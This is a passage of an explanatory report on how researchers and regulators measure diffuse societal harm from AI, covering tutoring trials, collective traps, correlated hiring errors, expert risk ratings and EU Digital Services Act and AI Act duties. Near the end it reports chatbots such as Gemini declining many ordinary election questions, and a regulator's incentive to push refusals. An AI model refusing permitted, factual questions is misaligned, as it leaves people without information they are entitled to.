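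The loss could still be a spillover. Students who used the assistant said they asked instructors fewer questions, so their classmates may have heard fewer answers, and some instructors may have taught differently once the assistant was there. Randomising instructors would capture such changes, which randomising students within each class would miss. A few strict graders among the 30 instructors could also have produced much of the loss by chance. The trial can't separate these explanations, so it is weak evidence that using an AI tutor lowers grades.

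Spillovers are clearer when the people tested are not the ones using the AI. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* describes a trial that gave some teachers an AI teaching assistant. Their students felt less motivated to learn, and those whose teachers had been weaker to begin with also scored lower on final exams. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the teachers saved time, so a survey of teachers alone would have recorded a success. A trial can measure harms along with benefits such as saved time, which critics often say research on harm leaves out, provided the researchers measure everyone affected.

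### What people can do without the AI

Many early studies tested people while they could still use the AI, which shows what they can produce with help. To learn whether people are losing skills, researchers have to test them without it.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) compared nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot, a version that gave hints instead of answers, or no AI. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48% and the hinting version by 127%. In an exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used the hinting version did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

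Later trials also suggest that design matters a great deal. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors built their own AI tools for a trial with 7,200 students over three semesters. Students learned more, though their engagement and satisfaction did not change. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) individually randomised more than 6,000 American pupils and tested them a week after they practised maths. The most encouraging results came from combining AI with a program that required three correct answers in a row before pupils could move on, but even those gains were marginal.

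How such results look depends on the baseline. The hinting chatbot in Turkey did no measurable harm to exam scores compared with no AI, but it prevented a substantial loss compared with the ordinary chatbot, which students can easily get for themselves. The right baseline depends on the question. A school deciding whether to buy a tutor needs the comparison with what its pupils already use, while someone asking what AI has done to education needs the comparison with no AI. Researchers should report both comparisons where they can.

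These tests measure what the person taking them has lost. Other people also lose if fewer students grow up able to check an AI's answers, but researchers would have to follow whole schools or professions for years to measure that loss.

### Staggered rollouts, bans and outages

Researchers can seldom assign whole towns at random to receive a product, but companies and governments sometimes create a similar comparison by accident when they introduce it in some places before others. With such a *staggered rollout*, researchers subtract the change in places that don't yet have the product from the change in places that do.

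Facebook opened to American colleges one after another from 2004. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared students at colleges that had Facebook with students at colleges that did not yet, and found that its arrival made mental health worse. Because Facebook reached a whole campus at about the same time, the estimate includes any effect on students who never joined.

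*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, and agents with access solved 15% more problems an hour on average. During software outages, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it. The outages were an unplanned test of unaided skill, and the agents seem to have learned from the AI. The Polish doctors who found fewer growths without AI seem to have lost skill instead. Agents could read and remember each suggestion, while software that marks a growth on a screen may teach a doctor less.

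A national ban lets researchers compare people who lost access to a tool with people in other countries who kept it. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023, after an order from the data protection authority. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered, while more Italians began using tools to get round the block. The drop probably includes time spent finding those tools and so overstates how much the programmers depended on ChatGPT. A month is also too short to show whether they would have started sharing more answers in public again.

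| What researchers compare | What they can find | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals in one place | The effect of using AI on the user | Anything that affects both groups |
| Classes or instructors | Also effects on classmates and on teaching | Effects across a whole school |
| Schools, towns or campuses | Also local spillovers, such as competition for jobs | National and global effects |
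| Countries | Effects on a country's media, courts or labour market | Global effects, and other differences between the countries |
| The same place before and after | Changes that reach everyone | Whatever else changed at the same time |

The method in the last row is often the only option for measuring harm to a global shared good. People in every country read PubMed Central, so there is no unaffected copy of the archive to compare it with, and Zhao and colleagues had to use the error rate from earlier years as their baseline. Researchers can sometimes do better by comparing parts of the same resource, such as Wikipedia subjects that ChatGPT covers well and those it covers badly. This comparison can fail if the decline of one subject takes readers away from the others.

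### Collective traps

Economists can also ask people how much they would pay to live in a place without a product. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues did this with more than 1,000 American college students in *Product market traps in social media* (2026). They were looking for a *product market trap*, also called a *collective trap*, in which people use something because others do, even though they would rather it didn't exist.

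The researchers first asked students how much they would need to be paid to switch off their own TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks. Students knew that the researchers would later draw a sum at random and offer it only to people whose answers suggested they would accept it, so exaggerating could lose them an offer worth having. The researchers then asked how much students would need to be paid, or would themselves pay, to have the accounts of everyone taking part at their university switched off.

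| Average for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user wants to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment a user wants if the researchers ask others to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| What a user would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| What a student would pay for everyone to quit, counting non-users | $43 | $9 |

On a campus with 10,000 TikTok users, the usual method would value four weeks of the app at $550,000, the amount it would take to get users to leave one by one. Together, the same users would pay $240,000 to have it removed for everyone. Fear of missing out is the main reason 40% of TikTok users and 76% of Instagram users gave for staying. Non-users suffer too, and 83% of those without TikTok would pay something for its removal. None of these students has an injury to report, and the users would appear in a company's records as satisfied customers.

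The evidence for a trap is weaker for Instagram, since only 46% of its users put a negative value on it. The answers also depend on the question. About 60% of TikTok users would pay for a four-week shutdown, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without the app, perhaps because a month off appeals to more people than losing it for good. The respondents were also college students, who are not typical users. As a check, the researchers asked about Maps, an app with no social side, and only 5% wanted a world without it.

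This method addresses two of the general objections to measuring societal harm. It uses an explicit baseline, a campus where nobody has the app, and the people affected decide what that change is worth. It also counts benefits, because students who enjoy TikTok give it a higher value. But people can only put a price on losses they notice. Someone who doesn't realize that they can no longer check a claim, or that their doctor relies on an invented study, has no reason to offer money for a remedy. People with more to spend also count for more in the totals.

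Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, applied part of the method to AI. They asked roughly 2,000 parents of teenagers what they would pay for a three-month AI subscription, worth $60, to help with schoolwork. The average amount rose by more than 60% as the share of other teenagers using AI went from 20% to 80%. Some parents also read about the fall in unaided maths scores in the Turkish trial. They became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on skills, but offered about the same for the subscription. They were more likely to favour a ban, with 57% wanting no student to use AI, against 44% of the other parents.

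This looks like a trap, but the researchers asked a yes-or-no question about the ban and did not put a price on it. Half of the people who tried the survey failed a question about how the payment worked, so the final sample may be unusually attentive. A fuller test would ask parents how much they would need to be paid to keep AI from their own child for a term, and how much they would pay, or need to be paid, for the whole school to give it up. Researchers could ask scientists the same two questions about their own use and their field's. Scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers, so a scientist might feel unable to stop alone but prefer that everyone in the field stop.

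### When every system fails the same person

The methods described so far compare people with and without AI. *Ecosystem-level analysis* instead looks at all the AI systems that people encounter, to see whether they fail the same people. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues introduced the term in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023). Across eleven datasets of text, images and speech, they found what they call *systemic failure*, in which every available system gets the same person wrong.

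Less accurate systems will fail more people in common by chance alone, so *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) corrects for accuracy:

homogenisation = observed rate of failure by every system / rate expected by chance

Suppose three chatbots each give wrong medical advice to 10% of users. If their errors were unrelated, all three would be wrong for 10% × 10% × 10% of users, or 1 in 1,000. If all three are in fact wrong for 50 in 1,000, the ratio of observed to expected shared errors is 50. Each company can truthfully report that its chatbot is right 90% of the time, but those 50 users would get wrong advice even if they asked all three.

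Hiring provides the best evidence from real decisions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined software from pymetrics, a company whose models screen job applicants for many employers. Where two employers use the same model, a rejection by one guarantees a rejection by the other. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten. If the decisions were independent, ten applications would be enough to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, but with the actual models an applicant would need 25.

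Having firms use different models may not do much to stop the same applicants from being rejected everywhere. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated 20 firms, each of which used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of that 20% may have been unsuited to the job. Every simulated firm had the same vacancy, so even accurate rankings would have rejected many of the same people.

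One objection is that the number of jobs stays the same, so shared hiring software changes only who goes without one. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) considers the reply that people shut out everywhere could reasonably reject the arrangement, but only if an alternative that imposes little burden would reduce the exclusion rather than move it to others. Spreading rejections more evenly might meet that condition, because ten people out of work for a month each are probably better off than one person out for ten months.

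No single applicant could discover this, because each rejection looks like ordinary bad luck. Employers couldn't either, because each sees only its own decisions. The researchers needed one supplier's records across many employers, and even those records leave out employers who use other suppliers.

### Expert ratings and composite indices

Governments with limited money want to know which harms are worst, but no experiment can compare false references with cyberattacks, so one approach is to ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the *Delphi method*, in which experts give ratings anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). They put false information among the five most severe, and gave 18 of the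 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if organisations carry on as they are.

The scale can count diffuse harm because a catastrophe can mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democratic norms. But these levels don't match. Equating a million deaths with $100 billion implies a value of $100,000 per life, whereas US regulators typically use about $13 million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions may not be equivalent and that small changes could move a risk across the 10% line.

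Adding up the ratings would also count some harms twice, because the risks overlap. An AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they were mostly different descriptions of the same few disasters, it could be little more than the 21.5% that experts gave dangerous capabilities. So the ratings are better for ranking risks than for adding them up. They are also expert opinions, and people who agree to rate 24 AI risks may worry about AI more than most.

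Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, measure how unevenly severity is spread across recorded AI incidents. They start from the *Gini index*, which economists use to measure how unevenly a country's income is shared. It is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person has it all.

Each incident in the data has three severity scores for each kind of harm, covering direct harm, indirect harm and harm that the classifier inferred. The ordinary Gini index requires a single ranking from mildest to worst, which three scores don't provide. The *Lorenz zonoid* requires no ranking. For every possible group of incidents, one calculates the group's share of all incidents and its share of each kind of severity, and plots these shares as a point. The zonoid is the solid shape that just encloses all the points, and it is fatter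 when a few incidents account for most of the severity. In a worked example with five incidents and two scores, the worst incident is 20% of the total number but accounts for 37% of one kind of severity and 31% of the other.

Environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms were the most concentrated. This finding could help an investigator decide where a few cases deserve close study, but it does not measure the total amount of harm. A Gini index, which measures concentration, would stay the same if twice as many incidents occurred at every level of severity. Concentration is also an odd guide to diffuse harm, which consists largely of small losses to many people.

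The index is also limited by gaps in its data. Its 1,498 incidents come from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology tracker that classifies entries from the AI Incident Database. Of these, 567 are classified under malicious actors and 24 under socioeconomic and environmental harms. No formula can give weight to incidents that nobody recorded, and a single score makes their absence harder to notice than a list of cases would.

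### When an indicator becomes a target

Any of these measures could stop working once money or reputation depends on it, a problem known as *Goodhart's law*. Suppose a regulator fined AI companies according to the share of their chatbots' references that don't exist. The cheapest response would be to make each chatbot cite only works it can find in a library catalogue, whether or not they support the claim. Invented references would disappear from the statistics, but the medical literature might be no more reliable. Its errors would also be harder to catch, because a reader can find out in seconds that a paper doesn't exist but has to read a real one to learn that it doesn't support the claim.

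Tests of unaided skill have the same weakness, because a school judged on them can drill its pupils for the test. The prices students give in a collective-trap study could also be distorted if the students knew their answers would decide whether the university banned an app.

Researchers can make a measure harder to game by using several methods and not announcing in advance which ones. The Columbia team's audit of PubMed Central was hard to game because authors and publishers didn't know it was coming. A regulator that repeated it every year would lose that advantage and would need to add checks that are harder to fool, such as having specialists read a random sample of cited papers to see whether they support the claims they are cited for.

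## Can regulators require companies to assess harm to society?

Environmental law has dealt with victimless damage for decades. If a factory's waste kills the insects in a protected stream, the neighbours may have lost nothing worth suing over. Under the EU's Environmental Liability Directive of 2004, a public authority can still make the company restore the stream. Other EU rules require developers to study a large project's likely effects in advance, so that the authority can act before any damage happens. The EU now applies a version of this approach to online services and AI.

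### Smuha's three proposals

Smuha draws on environmental law because societal harm, like pollution, often builds up from many acts that each do little damage, and it may become visible only years later.

She first proposes impact assessments for AI systems that public bodies want to use in their decisions. Before buying or designing a system, a body would study its likely effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, publish the study and invite public comments. Once the system was running, the body would evaluate it regularly, and independent auditors could check it. In the hypothetical benefits office whose staff lost the ability to catch errors, a commenter could have asked at the start how the office planned to maintain their skills.

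Smuha also wants an agency to monitor AI's effects on society, much as the European Environment Agency publishes independent information about air and water. She concedes that the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill. She proposes breaking it into more concrete elements, as the non-profit World Justice Project does in its Rule of Law Index. For courts, those elements might include waiting times and the share of filings that cite invented cases.

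Smuha's remaining proposal is to extend three procedural rights from European environmental law to AI systems that public bodies use, and perhaps to private services that shape public life, such as social media. Under that law, people can ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason, comment on planned decisions, and go to court to challenge decisions that ignored these rights. Nobody would have to show that an AI system had harmed them personally, a requirement that defeated 6,332 of the plaintiffs in *TransUnion*.

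Smuha does not claim that environmental law always works or that the analogy always holds. A major practical difference is that inspectors can sample a river above and below a factory using methods set out in EU standards, while an AI impact assessment can run to hundreds of pages without containing a comparable pair of measurements.

She criticised the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act for keeping companies' risk assessments private and giving citizens no right to complain. The final Act lets anyone complain to a national authority, and it requires public bodies to assess how high-risk systems will affect fundamental rights. It does not require these bodies to invite public comments, and it creates no equivalent of the environment agency.

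### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closer to Smuha's first proposal, although lawmakers wrote it mainly for social networks, online shops and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

Article 34 requires these companies to look for *systemic risks* that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services. They must do so every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks, according to *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, a copy of the law from the compliance firm Prighter. They have to consider how severe and how probable each risk is, and how their algorithms, moderation, advertising and use of data affect it. The Act lists four groups of systemic risk but does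 not define the term. The examples and measures in the table are hypothetical ones for a chatbot.

| Risks listed in Article 34 | Example for a chatbot | A figure that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of illegal content | It invents a crime and attributes it to a real person | Share of test questions about real people that produce a false accusation |
| Negative effects on fundamental rights, including a free and varied press | Readers get the news from summaries and stop visiting newspapers' sites | Visits to news sites per 1,000 questions, compared with an ordinary search page |
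| Negative effects on public debate, elections and public security | It gives the wrong deadline for registering to vote | Share of test questions about voting that it answers wrongly |
| Negative effects on public health, children, and physical and mental well-being | It agrees with a user's delusions | Rate of such replies before and after a model update |

The Act covers "actual or foreseeable" negative effects, so none of the groups requires a victim, a date or proof that harm has occurred. All three forms of diffuse harm can therefore count. The list does not include public knowledge in general, but a company could hardly deny that false references in medical papers might affect public health.

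Article 35 then requires the company to reduce the risks it has found. According to the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the measures must be reasonable, proportionate and effective, and the company must pay particular attention to their effect on fundamental rights. Possible measures include changing the service's design, terms and conditions, or moderation.

Under Article 37, the company pays an independent organisation to audit its compliance at least once a year. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to adopt the recommendations or explain why it will not. The company must publish the audit within three months of receiving it, together with the risk assessment and the measures taken (Council of the European Union, 2022, the official text of the Act). It may remove confidential information from the public version but must send the complete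 one to the regulators.

Article 40 lets outsiders do their own research. A researcher who meets conditions such as independence from commercial interests can apply for internal data to study a systemic risk or check whether the company's measures against it are adequate. The regulator in the country where the company has its European base makes the final decision. Other researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, can use whatever data is publicly accessible on the service. A chatbot might have very little such data because its conversations are private.

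The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### The first assessments

Nineteen platforms and search engines published their first assessments and audits in November 2024. The documents ran to thousands of pages, and readers outside expert circles largely ignored them, according to the legal website Lawfare. Albert (2024) noted in *DSA risk assessment reports* that the publications had already raised questions about timing, format and how much the companies had redacted.

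Several companies rated each risk before and after their safeguards, using scales they had designed themselves. Unless the ratings are based on measured quantities, nobody can compare one company's change from high to medium with another company's rating or with the same company's rating from the year before.

Knight Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that YouTube considered whether its design might contribute to addictive behaviour in children, and pointed to screen time limits and similar tools. YouTube did not describe whether those tools reduce the risk. Suppose children watched for 90 minutes a day before YouTube introduced reminders and 88 minutes afterwards. The reminders would look nearly useless, but they might have prevented a rise to 100 minutes. To find out, YouTube would have to show reminders to a randomly chosen half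 of its young users, which it could easily do because it tests new features all the time.

The Knight Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, found the same problem across the first round. The companies were vague about their data, metrics and methods, and mostly gave too little attention to how the design of their platforms creates risk. Researchers also lacked the data to check the companies' conclusions. Liberties' *A Critical Look at the DSA's First Risk Assessments* also found serious gaps in the sections on elections and public debate, which the European civil liberties group reviewed with the European Partnership for Democracy. These reviewers were campaigning for more disclosure, so they were unlikely to be satisfied. Regulators have seen unredacted versions that may contain more figures, but measures missing from the published text do not help the public.

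Another limitation of the assessments is that each company assesses only its own service, which better metrics would not change. Smuha points out that societal harm often comes from the combined actions of many companies, so none of them feels responsible. If ten chatbots each reduced the number of questions on a programmers' forum by 5%, each company could call its effect small, but the forum would have lost about 40% of its questions. The EU publishes a yearly overview based on the companies' assessments. Creatives Unite's *First DSA Report Points to Key Systemic Risks on Large Online Platforms* says the first one covered mental health, threats to democracy and the effect of generative AI on platforms. Adding up such effects would still require every company to measure the same thing in the same way.

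### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a *very large online search engine*. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* (2026) calls it the first generative AI service to come under the Act's strictest rules. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, compared with 119 million for Microsoft's Bing and 364 million for Google Search, according to PPC Land (2026).

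ChatGPT is an unusual kind of search engine, and the Commission calls it a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. In *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* (2026), the legal scholar Tobias Mast considers the classification defensible but expects its consequences to depend on how the Commission applies it, since ChatGPT works differently from an ordinary search engine.

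How much OpenAI must assess depends on whether the duties cover all of ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say that the 159.1 million are users of the search function, only part of ChatGPT's audience in the EU. The Commission's decision does not appear to separate search from ordinary chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating chat as a "related system", which Article 34 also covers, but the question is open. On a narrow reading, OpenAI would have to assess the harm from references that ChatGPT found on the web and misdescribed, but not from those it invented without searching. Some harm to mental health would also be left out, because a user may confide in ChatGPT for hours without triggering a search.

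Under any reading, OpenAI has to consider more than the wording of ChatGPT's answers. Vermeulen and Lemoine think it should examine how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects newspapers' visibility. It must also account for the advertisements it began showing European users in August. OpenAI changes its models often, and it must first assess any update that could critically affect a listed risk. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) warns that companies have little guidance on how to do these assessments for generative AI.

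Sources give different deadlines. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) gives the services four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". PPC Land gives the end of December, which fits that period. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gives the end of November, which would be only three months after notification and looks like a mistake.

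No assessment of ChatGPT had been published by early December 2026, and none was due. The public will probably wait much longer, because OpenAI can withhold the assessment until three months after its first audit. The Commission designated the first platforms in April 2023, and DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports* (2024) gave the end of November 2024, 19 months later, as the expected date for their reports. On the same timetable, OpenAI's would appear around the end of March 2028.

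### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" in a different sense. It concerns general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and defines a systemic risk by three features:

- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
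- It can spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Developers of such models must assess and reduce systemic risks.

The phrase "society as a whole" seems to cover diffuse harm, but a company could use the first feature to argue that invented references are not a risk specific to advanced capabilities. Weaker models invent references too, often more than the best ones do. The DSA avoids this problem because its strictest rules depend on how many users a service has. A company would find it harder to make this argument about the decline in shared knowledge that Acemoglu and colleagues describe, since in their model the damage grows as the advice becomes more accurate.

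The voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the details. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale

Only harmful manipulation comes close to the harms that the usual counts miss, but it concerns persuasion campaigns. It does not cover a chatbot that gives millions of people slightly wrong answers without any strategy to persuade them.

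For everything else, the code requires the company to list other risks that its model might pose and decide which of them are systemic. The code's examples include risks to public mental health, risks to democratic processes, and risks from false content. It also describes characteristics that make a risk more likely to be systemic. One is that the harm can happen too quickly for countermeasures to keep up, which gives some support to a company that prefers not to study slow harm. Another is that the damage is irreversible, which would help the case for including lost expertise.

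OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it must show some other way that it complies with the AI Act. According to the Act's preamble, regulators should presume that a model built into a service under the DSA's strictest rules meets the Act's corresponding duties, unless a significant risk appears that the DSA does not cover. OpenAI's DSA assessment may therefore become the main document in which the company has to consider ChatGPT's effects on society.

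### The American accord

The United States has no federal equivalent. In September 2026, AI companies agreed to voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

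Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to govern itself, such as rules on who must approve a model's release. An auditor can check whether the company followed them. This helps prevent accidents, but a company could follow every procedure while its chatbot slowly made medical research less reliable. OpenAI has two deadlines at about the same time, and only the European one requires it to examine ChatGPT's effects on public health or elections.

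| | Digital Services Act | AI Act and its code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | Yes | The Act is, the code is optional | No |
| Who is covered | Services with 45 million or more EU users | Developers of the most capable models | Companies that agree |
| What they examine | Four listed groups of risks | Four named risks, plus others the company selects | Internal controls |

California's SB 53 is a closer comparison because it requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. However, it counts a risk as catastrophic only if the harm would come from a single incident.

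### Is systemic risk too vague to enforce?

A company can tell whether it has reported a death within 15 days, but it is much harder to tell whether it has done enough about "negative effects on civic discourse". A law that nobody can be sure of obeying gives officials wide discretion over whom to punish.

The European Commission's case against the online shop Temu shows how a regulator can enforce the duty anyway. In May 2026, the Commission fined Temu for a poor risk assessment, according to its *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site, and had not properly considered how its recommendations might spread illegal goods. When an independent organisation bought products from Temu for the Commission, a very high percentage of the selected chargers failed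 basic safety tests. The Commission could therefore show that Temu had seriously underestimated the risk, and did not need to find anyone injured by a charger.

The case took two years from Temu's designation to the fine, and it depended on an agreed test for chargers. No equivalent test exists for public debate. The Commission has begun to address less tangible harm, issuing preliminary findings on the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in July 2026, but it has not made a final decision. For now, the duty seems enforceable where someone can measure a failure rate, such as the share of references that don't exist, and largely untested elsewhere.

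### Does it invite control of speech?

Somebody has to decide which effects on elections or public debate are negative, and a government could use that power against its critics. Such decisions can quickly become political, as they did in Romania. In November 2024, Călin Georgescu, an ultranationalist and pro-Russian candidate, unexpectedly won the first round of the presidential election. Local civil society groups accused TikTok of amplifying his campaign, and the constitutional court annulled the vote. People who thought he had manipulated the platform wanted TikTok to intervene sooner, while his supporters thought the authorities were overriding voters.

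Defenders of the Act reply that it protects speech too. Under Article 34, infringing freedom of expression counts as a risk, so a company that deleted lawful opinions would have to assess the risk it created. A company can also change its design without deleting anything, for instance by recommending fewer videos from strangers. This reply is sound in principle, but a company that fears a fine may still remove too much. The EFF, an American digital rights group, warns that some measures, such as age verification, can undermine fundamental rights.

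The greater danger with a chatbot is that it will stop answering questions, rather than that the company will delete someone's post. In 2024, Google had its Gemini chatbot decline many questions about elections. A regulator could reduce the incentive to refuse by judging companies on checkable facts, such as voting deadlines, and counting refusals as well as errors. Requiring a chatbot to check whether a reference exists poses little threat to freedom of speech.

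### Do companies grade themselves?

Under both European laws, the company writes the assessment and chooses the methods. Under the DSA, it also pays the auditor. Companies are unlikely to volunteer their worst figures, particularly when plaintiffs can use them in court.

Environmental law has the same weakness, because developers usually pay for their own impact studies. Defenders of self-assessment answer that the company knows its product best and that outsiders can check its work. Temu assessed its own risks, for example, and the Commission found fault with the assessment. The DSA's data access rules could let outsiders check a chatbot company's work too. AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy group, is already using them to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. From January, researchers will be able to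 request similar data from OpenAI without needing an invitation from the company, like the one Anthropic gave researchers in its pilot.

Germany's regulator had received only eight applications for internal data by the end of 2025, and the applicants withdrew six of them, PPC Land reports. The detailed rules had been in force for about two months by then, so the number is a poor guide to how the system will eventually work. A company can ask the regulator to narrow a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security.

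Even an honest company with a strict auditor could not assess all harm to society, because its records cover only conversations with its AI. Measuring the wider effects would take studies that compare whole schools, towns or countries, and neither European law requires a company to pay for one. The monitoring agency that Smuha proposed in 2021 could run such studies, but the EU has not created it.
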